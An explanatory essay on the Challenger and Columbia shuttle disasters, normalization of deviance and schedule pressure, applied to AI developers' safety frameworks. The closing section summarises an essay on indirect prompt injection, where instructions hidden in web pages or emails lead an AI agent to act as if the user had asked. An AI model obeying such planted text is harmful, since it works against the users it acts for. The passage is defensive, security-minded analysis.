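# The Challenger and Columbia disasters as safety-culture lessons for AI organizations

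## What happened to Challenger and Columbia, and what did the investigators find?

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986. Another shuttle, Columbia, broke apart over Texas on 1 February 2003, sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing. All seven crew members died in each accident. Both accidents began with a fault that NASA had seen on earlier flights and judged acceptable. Writers on AI safety have cited them as warnings to the companies that train the most capable AI models.

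The comparison rests on a similar process, in which the organization that wants to go ahead also judges whether it is safe enough to do so. NASA put each shuttle through a formal review and then decided whether to launch. An AI developer trains a model and runs evaluations to test what it can do and how it behaves. The developer then uses its own safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it will respond to any it finds, to decide whether to release the model.

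### The booster joint, 1977 to 1985

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments in Utah, under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside, the second as a backup to the first. In June 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in detail what went wrong with these joints. It is usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, former Secretary of State William Rogers.

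The designers expected the pressure of ignition to push the two sides of the joint together. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a casing with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the sides instead moved apart by as much as 0.052 inches. Such movement loosened the seal in the milliseconds when it had to work. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement mattered much, but Marshall's engineers thought it did. In October 1977, Marshall engineer Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted two more memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

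The shuttle first flew in April 1981. On its second flight, that November, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 53 thousandths of an inch. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the rings. The managers at the top-level review for the next flight did not hear of the erosion. No later flight produced deeper erosion in that type of joint on any booster that NASA recovered intact.

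By late 1982, after further tests, Marshall's managers had concluded that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. In December they reclassified the joint from "Criticality 1R", where the R stood for redundancy, to "Criticality 1", which meant that its failure alone could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Shuttle rules required a backup for such a part, so the joint now needed a waiver, a formal decision to fly without meeting a stated safety requirement. Headquarters signed one in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers told the Commission that even after the change they still counted on the second ring in all but the worst case, and most of the problem reports continued to describe the joint as 1R.

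O-ring erosion became common in 1984. Inspectors had found only one damaged ring in these joints in the first nine flights, but from the tenth flight on, more than half the missions had at least one. A likely cause was NASA's leak test, in which technicians checked the seals with compressed air. When they raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, the air blew holes through the putty that shielded the rings, and the holes then channeled hot gas onto them. Engineers at both organizations understood this but kept the higher pressure to be certain that the rings had passed the test. They defended continued flight by calculating that gas could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch from a ring, while a ring missing 95 thousandths had still held in the laboratory. That left a safety margin of about five percent, though later tests raised the tolerable loss to 125 thousandths.

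In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53 °F, the coldest launch until then. Soot got past primary rings in both boosters, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leakage more likely and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". By the top-level review, Marshall's eighteen-page briefing had shrunk to a single chart with no mention of temperature. In Thiokol's bench tests that spring, a squeezed ring at 100 °F kept contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 °F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

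Then, in June, engineers opened a joint at the booster's nozzle from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. It had lost 171 thousandths of an inch, against a predicted maximum of 70, and the gas had begun to erode the backup ring. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal notice that a problem is serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. He told the Commission that the constraint required his project to show before each flight that the latest damage lay within past experience. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report the constraint to the shuttle program's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Marshall did not report it, and neither those managers nor headquarters knew it existed.

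Thiokol's engineers were by now alarmed. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, wrote to his management in July that a failure in one of the joints between segments would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In August Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the whole history of erosion and recommended speeding up work on a repair while continuing to fly. In December, at Marshall's request, Thiokol proposed closing the problem in the tracking system although the repair was unfinished. Five days before Challenger's launch, someone marked it closed. Mulloy called the entry an error, but it kept the constraint from coming up as an open item when managers reviewed the flight.

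### The night of 27 January 1986

NASA certified each shuttle through a flight readiness review, a series of meetings that began with written certificates from the contractors and ended at headquarters about two weeks before launch. Challenger's ended on 15 January. The Rogers Commission went through several inches of paper from all the meetings and found no mention of the O-ring problem.

On the afternoon of the 27th, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site was forecast to fall as low as 18 °F overnight. At 8:45 that evening they joined a teleconference with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented their recommendation not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53 °F, the lowest temperature yet flown. But Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and someone on the line pointed out that soot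 had also got past a ring at 75 °F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, which might ground the shuttle until April.

Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers made the decision among themselves. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative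 at Kennedy, kept arguing for a delay after the call ended. Nobody told the launch director or the two senior officials above Marshall in the decision chain about the dispute.

The joints were at about 31 °F the next morning. A joint in the right booster failed, hot gas burned through it, and the shuttle broke up.

### What the Rogers Commission found

The Rogers Commission called the decision to launch flawed. It found that the officials who made the decision did not know about the recent history of the O-rings, the contractor Thiokol's initial recommendation against launching, or its engineers' continuing opposition. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched had they known. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, to please a major customer. Marshall's managers disputed this. Mulloy testified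 that Thiokol itself had asked for the break, and Hardy testified that the discussion was like many others before a flight and that anyone could have spoken.

The testimony on the burden of proof is harder to dismiss because it came from Lund, the man who changed his mind. He said that Thiokol normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that night his team was trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible because joints with the same trouble had held on earlier flights. Since the engineers had to prove danger, every gap in their data counted in favor of launching.

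During the teleconference, the managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which showed no pattern by temperature. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63 °F or colder, but on only three of the twenty at 66 °F or warmer. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison, though the data were available, so the engineers argued without their strongest evidence. For the longer history of flights, the Commission adopted Feynman's description of "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to think the next flight less risky.

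After many hours of testimony, the Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff, and it learned that no one had thought to invite any of them to the teleconference. The safety offices at Marshall and Kennedy reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. The chief engineer at headquarters had a staff of twenty, one of whom spent a quarter of his time on shuttle safety and reliability and another a tenth. Marshall had been losing safety staff while the number of flights rose, apparently because NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982 and thought routine flights needed less checking.

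The flight schedule was part of the problem. NASA flew nine missions in 1985, had scheduled 15 for 1986, and projected 24 a year by 1990. According to the Commission, nine had already strained the system, and 15 would probably have exceeded its capacity. Technicians had taken 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready. Flights were so close together that Challenger's readiness review took place while the previous mission was still in orbit, and that mission returned with more O-ring erosion. The Commission described pressure from commitments to customers and from NASA's own ambitions for the shuttle. It also looked for outside pressure to launch on 28 January, including a rumored link to the President's State of the Union address, and found none.

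### What NASA changed after 1986, and what it did not

The Commission asked for a new joint and a flight rate that matched NASA's resources. It also asked for a safety office, independent of the shuttle program, whose head would report to NASA's Administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency.

NASA did much of this. It redesigned the joint, did not fly the shuttle again until September 1988, and moved control of the program to headquarters. It also shifted many satellites to other rockets and cut its projected flight rate to at most 14 a year, as it reported in *Implementation of the Recommendations*. NASA created the safety office and brought in George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to run it. It went further than the request by having a new safety panel report to the safety chief instead of the shuttle's program manager. GAO, the auditing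 office of the US Congress, noted this arrangement, which NASA officials defended as giving the panel more independence.

NASA's new headquarters safety office had no direct authority over the safety staff at the space centers. Each center kept its own safety organization, which answered to the center's director, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's (CAIB) *Report Volume I* (2003). The shuttle program also lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over the decade before the Columbia accident, and NASA handed some of its safety oversight to contractors. The CAIB concluded that the weak response to unexpected damage, the silent safety program and the schedule pressure had all returned before Columbia's last flight.

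### The foam

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's large external fuel tank. Workers shaped some of it by hand, including the two ramps over the "bipod", the struts that held the nose of the orbiter (the winged part of the shuttle) to the tank. NASA's design rules allowed essentially no debris to come off the tank during launch, because it could strike the fragile heat shield. But the CAIB found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. The left bipod ramp, which could shed the largest pieces, had lost foam on 7 of the 72 missions where pictures showed the ramp, or about one in ten.

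The first known loss from that ramp, in 1983, was a piece of foam measuring 19 by 12 inches. NASA logged it as an "in-flight anomaly", a category that required someone to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the item once technicians had repaired the damaged tiles, though the paperwork did not address why the foam had come off. After a loss in 1992 left the largest patch of tile damage in the program's history, one office called the foam an accepted risk, which meant acknowledging a danger, while another said it was not a safety issue. NASA flew for ten years without resolving the contradiction. It did not notice two further losses until the CAIB had it search its old film.

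On 7 October 2002 a chunk of ramp foam 12 inches long came off during the launch of mission STS-112 and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended listing it as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier loss of ramp foam it knew of. A board under the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, declined and instead assigned the tank's engineers an "action" to find the cause. The deadline fell after the next launch, and it later slipped past the following one, which was Columbia's.

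At the readiness review for the next flight, on 31 October, the manager of the tank project argued that flights could continue because foam loss had never endangered a shuttle, experienced workers had applied the foam, and the design of the ramp had not changed. The last point was wrong, and the CAIB considered the rest very weak, since the chance of another loss was as high as before. No safety staff had taken part in the 1986 teleconference. The headquarters safety office did attend this review, but its presence did little good because it supplied a reassuring estimate instead of testing one. It estimated that the same area had a 99 percent chance of keeping its foam, but it had left out three known losses and averaged in the right-hand ramp, which had never shed any.

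The managers also had a deadline. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, and pausing to study the foam would have put that date at risk. According to the CAIB, the deadline appeared to have influenced the decision to keep flying.

### Columbia's last flight

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. Its readiness review had not discussed the foam, because program rules required discussion of open anomalies and the October foam loss had been classified only as an action. At 81.7 seconds after launch, a large piece of foam broke from the left bipod ramp and hit the front edge of the left wing a fifth of a second later.

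Analysts saw the strike on film the next day, but the pictures were too poor to show what it had done. Engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit, and the CAIB counted three requests. The head of the photo analysis group asked a launch manager on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day a contractor's manager asked by telephone, and Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, asked by email. None of the three went through the official channel. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, looked for a formal requirement behind the inquiries and found none. On 22 January, without consulting the damage team, she had NASA call off its approach to the Defense Department. The team's engineers then understood that they had to show a mandatory need for the pictures, which was hard to do without them, so the people who were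 worried had to prove the danger, as they had in 1986.

The mission's managers accepted an analysis that treated damage from the strike as something to repair after landing. On 1 February, air probably hotter than 5,000 °F entered the hole in the wing and melted the wing's aluminum frame from inside. The CAIB later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognized the damage early enough.

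### What the CAIB found

The CAIB wrote that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". By culture it meant the assumptions that employees bring to their work, which can survive reorganizations and changes of leadership. Safety culture is the part that shapes how an organization treats danger from day to day. The investigators found that NASA had relied on past success instead of engineering tests, that barriers between offices had held back safety information and stifled dissent, and that an informal chain of command had developed outside the rules. They used the sociologist Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe the long acceptance of both foam loss and O-ring erosion. Scholars still dispute whether managers had stopped seeing the danger or saw it and gave in to schedule pressure.

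The CAIB's main organizational recommendations dealt with powers that NASA had not reassigned in 1986. The board wanted an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's requirements and every waiver of them, so that no manager with a launch date to meet could waive requirements for his own project, as Mulloy had done six times. It wanted a safety organization with line authority at every level, which is close to what the Rogers Commission had asked for seventeen years earlier. It also called for an organization that learns from its own experience. The investigators had no confidence that other repairs would make the shuttle safer without these changes, which they expected people inside NASA to resist.

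## Did schedule pressure override the engineers, or had the danger come to seem normal?

In the popular account of Challenger, NASA's managers knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead because they were behind schedule. The Rogers Commission's report gave readers good reason to believe this, since it described an overloaded flight schedule, apparent rule-breaking and a dispute that never reached NASA's top officials. On this view, the remedy is to remove the managers responsible and protect engineers who object. Diane Vaughan rejected this account in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, arguing that managers and engineers had followed NASA's rules and had come, over years of ordinary work, to believe that damaged O-rings were safe to fly. If she is right, new managers in the same jobs would probably have made the same decision.

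### Vaughan's account

Vaughan started out believing the popular account. She recalled in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she was comparing cases of misconduct in organizations and expected NASA to provide one. To check, she compared the three most controversial rule violations reported by the Rogers Commission with NASA's written procedures. In the thirteenth month of her research, she found that all three actions had complied with the rules. She dropped her hypothesis and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, most of them with people who had never testified before the Commission.

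She told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (winter 2025–26) that part of the trouble was that the Commission had not understood the language NASA's managers used. Lawrence Mulloy's six waivers of the launch constraint show how that could happen. Mulloy believed he was doing what a constraint required, but to an outsider the waivers look like six decisions to ignore a ban.

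Vaughan found five steps that kept repeating. A flight returned with a sign of danger, the engineers formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. In February 1984, for example, a shuttle came back with erosion in two joints, and Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers reviewed the erosion and calculated that a small safety margin remained. On 30 March the top-level review approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", according to the Rogers Commission. That flight took off a week later and returned with more erosion.

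Each decision to accept damage started from the standard set by the last one. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the rings. By 1984 NASA accepted some erosion of the first ring, and in early 1985 it accepted soot that had got past that ring. The next problem was the nozzle ring that had never sealed. The engineers blamed a leak test whose pressure was too low to expose a bad seal, and they raised the pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle, it was also suspect for the other joints. Another member, Robert Hotz, asked whether NASA had loosened its criteria for flying as the damage increased. Mulloy agreed that it had for the ring that never sealed.

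This is what Vaughan means by the normalization of deviance. The people involved did not think they were breaking a standard, because each review had moved it. Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures* (2006) gives three causes of this normalization in both accidents.

One explanation is that the danger had come to seem normal under standards that the engineers and managers closest to the boosters developed among themselves. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and every mission brought surprises in many of its parts, so another surprise did not alarm them. Some signs of danger were mixed, because flights without damage followed flights with it and the engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Others seemed weak, like the damage after the cold launch of January 1985, since nobody expected such cold in Florida again. Eventually erosion in the booster joints became so common that it seemed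 to be part of how the joints worked.

Vaughan accepts that NASA was under production pressure, but she thinks people had absorbed it as part of doing the job well. The White House and Congress had accepted NASA's ambitious plans and then underfunded them. Meeting deadlines, respecting the hierarchy and following procedure became ordinary professional duties, so nobody had to order anyone to take a risk. NASA did stop flying for problems it considered serious, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but the schedule left no time for a thorough study of problems the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

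Her remaining cause is structural secrecy, in which the way an organization is set up keeps the people at the top uninformed without anyone having to conceal anything. Senior managers and safety staff depended on the project's own engineers for their information. Once those engineers had judged the erosion acceptable, that judgment went up the hierarchy in shorter and shorter briefings. The flight readiness reviews, which NASA had designed to be adversarial, then confirmed it.

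### Was it culture or power?

In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had explained the launch by culture instead of power. Marshall's managers could pressure a contractor that wanted to keep its customer, and Thiokol's managers could exclude their own engineers from the final decision. The two best-known dissenters also blamed the managers. Roger Boisjoly wrote and lectured about the launch as a failure of ethics. Allan McDonald, who had refused to sign Thiokol's recommendation to launch, told his side in a 2009 memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*.

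The record of the last seven months gives this objection considerable support, because it shows that three engineers at Thiokol did not think the damage was normal. In a July 1985 memo, Boisjoly called flying "without fear of failure" a "mistakenly accepted position" and said that the position had changed. In October Robert Ebeling, who managed the booster's ignition system, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the team working on a repair was constantly delayed. He later told the team that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When the Rogers Commission asked Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, why he had proposed closing the problem while it was still unsolved, he said, "Because I was asked to do it."

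But the same evidence supports Vaughan's account of the earlier years. Boisjoly conceded in his memo that people had accepted the position until then. Ebeling testified that he had voiced his concern, but "not to the right people", which is close to what Vaughan means by structural secrecy. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that, on the night before the launch, Mulloy answered Thiokol's engineers by repeating the case for flying that their company had made at earlier reviews. The engineers had to argue against years of Thiokol's approvals, which gave the managers more power. Vaughan's theory seems to explain best why NASA kept flying until the middle of 1985, while Perrow's objection applies most strongly to the months that followed and to the final night.

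The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) does not fully support either explanation. After ten hearings with 60 witnesses, the committee disagreed with the Rogers Commission's emphasis on poor communication. It found that information about the joints had reached every level of shuttle management, and it considered the fundamental problem to be "poor technical decision-making" over several years. Nobody had proposed grounding the shuttles, and NASA had chosen to keep flying during a 27-month repair program.

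This agrees with Vaughan that the engineering judgment was wrong, but it limits how much structural secrecy can explain. Even the Rogers Commission thought the August 1985 briefing gave headquarters enough information to require a repair before the next flight. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that NASA had put schedule and cost ahead of flight safety, and it accepted that Congress had helped create the pressure. It added that the head of Marshall's shuttle projects office might have violated the review policy by not reporting the teleconference. So although Vaughan found that three supposed violations were legitimate, this does not show that everyone followed the rules.

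### The theory applied to Columbia

The CAIB adopted Vaughan's theory in "History as Cause", chapter 8 of its report. Vaughan wrote the chapter herself, so it was not an independent test of her ideas. Her CV lists her as a consultant to the investigation and a member of the board's research and writing staff from February to September 2003. She was not a board member, but the board published the chapter as its own finding.

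The chapter traces the same process in the foam and the O-rings. In both cases the first decision to accept damage set a precedent, and NASA took later damage as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA's accumulated experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold each larger departure from the design. After Challenger, NASA began to label problems "in-family" if they resembled earlier ones, so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, but this also meant that familiar violations of the design rules got less attention.

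Before the first launch, NASA expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles and budgeted for replacing them. Foam damage therefore looked like a maintenance expense from the start, and the investigators found no trail of worried memos like the one at Thiokol. This is some of the best evidence for Vaughan, because for two decades before Columbia's last flight managers had hardly any dissent to override, and NASA kept flying despite the foam damage.

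Her theory fits the flight itself less well. Mission managers required engineers to use official channels but did not follow their own rules. They met irregularly and relied on a tile expert who lacked the knowledge to judge damage to the wing's front edge, which was made of a different material. Engineers with less standing had to supply data before anyone would listen. Rank mattered much as Perrow had argued, and the chapter acknowledges this at length.

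The chapter also disputes Richard Feynman's comparison of the launch decisions to Russian roulette. A player knows that the next shot may kill, whereas NASA's managers, who judged one launch at a time, thought the consequences of erosion were minor. One of them said that "we were just eroding rubber O-rings". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board still held individuals responsible for their decisions, but argued that replacing them would not solve the problem.

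### What a run of safe flights can prove

Even if the managers were sincere, they were more reassured by past flights than those flights justified. If every launch carries the same chance of disaster, p, and no launch affects another, the chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest disaster rate that n safe flights leave plausible. At any higher rate, a safe run that long would happen less than one time in twenty.

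| Safe flights in a row | Highest loss rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of such a run if the true rate is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 24, before Challenger | 11.7% per flight | 79% |
| 87, between the two accidents | 3.4% per flight | 42% |

NASA's record before Challenger was thus consistent with a loss rate of more than 1 in 9 flights. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 by this standard would have taken 299 flights without a loss. The two accidents came within 113 flights, a rate of about 1 in 57.

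In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman wrote that people at NASA and its contractors gave him very different estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. They ran from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. The 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident were weak evidence for choosing between the estimates, because a run that long was almost certain at the managers' rate and still 79 percent likely at the engineers' rate.

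Other evidence supported the engineers. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that these rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

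Engineers disagreed with each other about the risk, as well as with managers. For the main engines alone, Marshall's engineers estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 300 and their managers at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Rocketdyne's figure suggests that technical training alone did not protect people from overconfidence in their own product.

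Feynman also objected to how NASA reasoned about damage. Gas had eroded one ring to a depth of one-third of its radius, and a ring in a test had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge was designed not to crack at all, so any crack means the design has failed. The formula NASA used to predict erosion was no better support, because it was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value.

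He found the same drift in the main engines. Under the original rule, a part could fly for only half as long as two samples had run without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set their limit at 1,375 seconds of full power, the running time at which it had found the earliest cracks. People then argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke, which turned a safety problem into a maintenance problem. The drift was not inevitable, because NASA avoided it with the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested the software as a skeptical customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious.

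Feynman was undecided between Vaughan's account and the popular one. He thought managers might have quoted a 1 in 100,000 risk of failure to keep government money coming, or might have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. But he was clear that when engineering work could not keep up with the launch dates, people altered the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that flights could still go ahead on time. If that is right, schedule pressure and normalization were parts of one process, in which the pressure gave people a reason to relax the standard and the reviews made each relaxation look like sound engineering.

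### The missing flights on the temperature chart

The calculation from past flights assumes that they were all alike, but NASA had changed the putty, the casings and the leak test over the years. More importantly, safe launches in warmer weather gave almost no information about Challenger's last launch, which was 22 degrees colder than any before it.

Thiokol's engineers suspected as much but struggled to present it in the form NASA expected. Boisjoly could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data they had. Readiness reviews relied on measurements and calculated margins, which the engineers lacked because NASA had already classed erosion as acceptable and so had never paid for proper tests of it in the cold. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that some engineers on the call had relevant information but kept quiet because the joint was outside their specialty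 or they assumed that others had better data.

The engineers' numbers were misleading because they covered only the seven flights with damage to the joints between booster segments. The coldest of these, at 53 °F, had three incidents, the warmest, at 75 °F, had two, and the five in between had one each. With damage at both ends of the range, temperature seemed to make no difference. People had left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights contained no information about temperature. In *Challenger*, a teaching note on the data, Cherry wondered whether the engineers would have read the chart correctly if the warmest flight had shown one damaged ring instead of two.

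The link with cold became plain when the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights. All sixteen undamaged flights whose boosters were recovered had launched at 66 °F or warmer. The four coldest of the 23 flights all had damage, which would happen only about once in 250 times if temperature had no effect. The stronger leak test probably doesn't explain the pattern. All four cold flights came after NASA introduced it, but the same calculation for just the fifteen flights after that change still gives odds of about 1 in 90. Both figures somewhat overstate the case because the dividing line between cold and warm comes from the same data.

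In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from all 23 flights to estimate how the risk changed with temperature. They estimated that at Challenger's temperature of 31 °F, the chance of a catastrophic failure of these joints was 13 percent or more. Waiting until the joints reached 60 °F would have lowered the estimate to about 2 percent. The 13 percent figure is rough because it extends a curve to temperatures well below that of the coldest flight in the data, but anyone could have calculated it from records that existed that night.

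Dalal and his colleagues asked what would have counted as proof that the launch was unsafe. An estimated 13 percent risk of disaster would not have met the standard that Thiokol's engineers faced, because a safe flight was still much more likely. But that risk was more than ten thousand times what NASA's managers claimed. If the managers had needed to prove that the launch was safe, the same estimate would have stopped it.

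## What have writers on AI taken from the two disasters?

Writers on AI have drawn on both explanations of the Challenger launch, schedule pressure and the slow acceptance of danger, usually without choosing between them. An early example, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), sorts the dangers of AI into malicious use, competitive races, organizational accidents and AI systems that escape human control. It opens its section on organizational accidents with Challenger, using the disaster to argue that a catastrophe can happen without competitive pressure and that keeping up the pace of launches had taken priority over safety at NASA.

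### From Challenger to safety culture

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss Challenger alongside the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory, which killed at least 66 people. They think AI developers face a harder task than nuclear engineers because nobody fully understands how an AI model works inside, whereas nuclear engineers understand the theory of a reactor and test its parts under extreme conditions. They adopt Charles Perrow's view that complex systems will always have accidents, and conclude that an organization should concentrate on stopping small accidents from growing into catastrophes.

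In their view, this depends heavily on safety culture. Employees have to see safety as an aim of their work and be able to raise problems without fear of retaliation, and leaders have to show that they share that aim. People also need a "questioning attitude", the habit of looking for flaws in what the organization is doing. The opposite danger is alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to warnings because there are so many, which fairly describes the response to O-ring erosion by 1985.

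They also recommend several layers of defense, which safety specialists call the Swiss cheese model. Every safeguard has gaps, like the holes in a slice of cheese, but other safeguards can cover them. For an AI developer, the layers might include safety culture, information security, monitoring for unusual behavior, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Challenger also shows that layers of defense add much less protection when one mistake can defeat them all. The booster joint had two O-rings, but the same movement of the metal loosened both. NASA had four levels of readiness review, but all relied on the same engineers' analysis. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention such correlated failures but do not connect them with the shuttle.

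They would also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to make a positive case for safety before training a model and again before releasing it. The paper illustrates the need for this with a short piece of fiction, in which a company's chief risk officer warns that its safeguards against hacking are too weak for the next model. The other executives persuade the officer to approve it anyway, and a criminal then uses the model in a failed attack on a bank. When the officer asks to delay the following model, the chief executive answers that the last warning "turned out to be fine". The executives treat a near miss as evidence that their safeguards work, which is closer to the history of the O-rings than anything the paper says about Challenger itself.

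### Did NASA have competitors?

The claim that the Challenger disaster happened without competitive pressure is only partly right, because NASA was selling launches at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues correctly note, however, that the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by January 1986.

The Rogers Commission traced part of the schedule pressure to commitments to customers. When one customer asked to move the Westar satellite to a later flight, NASA changed the main cargo of four missions. NASA generally agreed to such requests and had never imposed the penalties it could have. After an engine shutdown on the launch pad, it moved a commercial cargo to the next flight to satisfy more customers, and the three or four flights after that were all delayed.

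These customers could also go elsewhere. According to an August 1985 article in The Christian Science Monitor, *Cloudy future overshadows shuttle success*, the European rocket Ariane was due to launch nine of that year's 21 communications satellites. NASA's Administrator, James Beggs, conceded that delays and foreign competition had seriously eroded the shuttle's commercial position. NASA was about to charge $71 million for a full cargo bay, although a mission cost about $200 million. It wanted to keep the price near $71 million after 1988 to compete with Ariane.

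Competing on price gave NASA another reason to fly as often as it could, because low prices depended on frequent launches. NASA had set its introductory price assuming it could spread the program's costs over 500 missions through 1991, but by 1985 the estimate was about 165.

The House Committee on Science and Technology linked NASA's neglect of safety to this competition. It found that Congress and the administration had treated "internationally competitive flight costs" as a near-term goal, and that NASA had tried to become a "quasicompetitive business operation".

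Ariane's own influence is harder to judge. The Rogers Commission's chapter on schedule pressure does not mention the rocket, and the rivalry may have become serious only shortly before the accident. According to NASA's history of the Johnson Space Center, in 1982 consultants estimated the cost of launching a satellite at $17.5 million on the shuttle and $31 million on Ariane, and the shuttle was fully booked through 1985.

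A narrower version of the claim is still true. NASA remained under production pressure after the Cold War race had faded, though some of that pressure had nothing to do with rivals. For example, NASA planned to carry two space probes into orbit in May 1986 with Centaur, a booster full of volatile fuel that would ride in the shuttle's cargo bay. Missing the launch dates would have meant waiting a year for the planets to line up again. NASA had granted several safety waivers for Centaur, and in the rush it left out improvements planned for a later military version. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million for safety and operational improvements to the two boosters.

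Challenger suggests that ending a race would leave other sources of pressure in place, though it does not show that disasters happen without competition. An AI developer with no close rival would still face pressure from customers, investors and its own announced release dates.

### Agents that nobody has attacked yet

In a December 2025 essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to indirect prompt injection, a type of attack on AI agents. Many companies now sell or use these agents, which read material such as web pages and emails and then act on a user's behalf, for example by running code or sending messages. An attacker can hide instructions in that material, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user.

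Rehberger argued that companies were treating the output of these models as reliable although they knew it was not. They let agents take actions with real consequences. Usually nothing went wrong, and over time the companies relaxed their precautions or dropped human checks. In his view they had mistaken the absence of a successful attack for good security. In a commentary on Rehberger's essay, also titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about the problem before an attack did real economic harm.

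A company that judges its agents safe because they have had no trouble is reasoning as NASA did from its safe flights, but on weaker evidence. NASA could open its recovered boosters and measure the damage. The company may have nothing to measure, and its good record may mean only that few attackers have tried. That record is little guide to how the agents would handle a determined attack, much as launches in warm weather were little guide to a launch in the cold.

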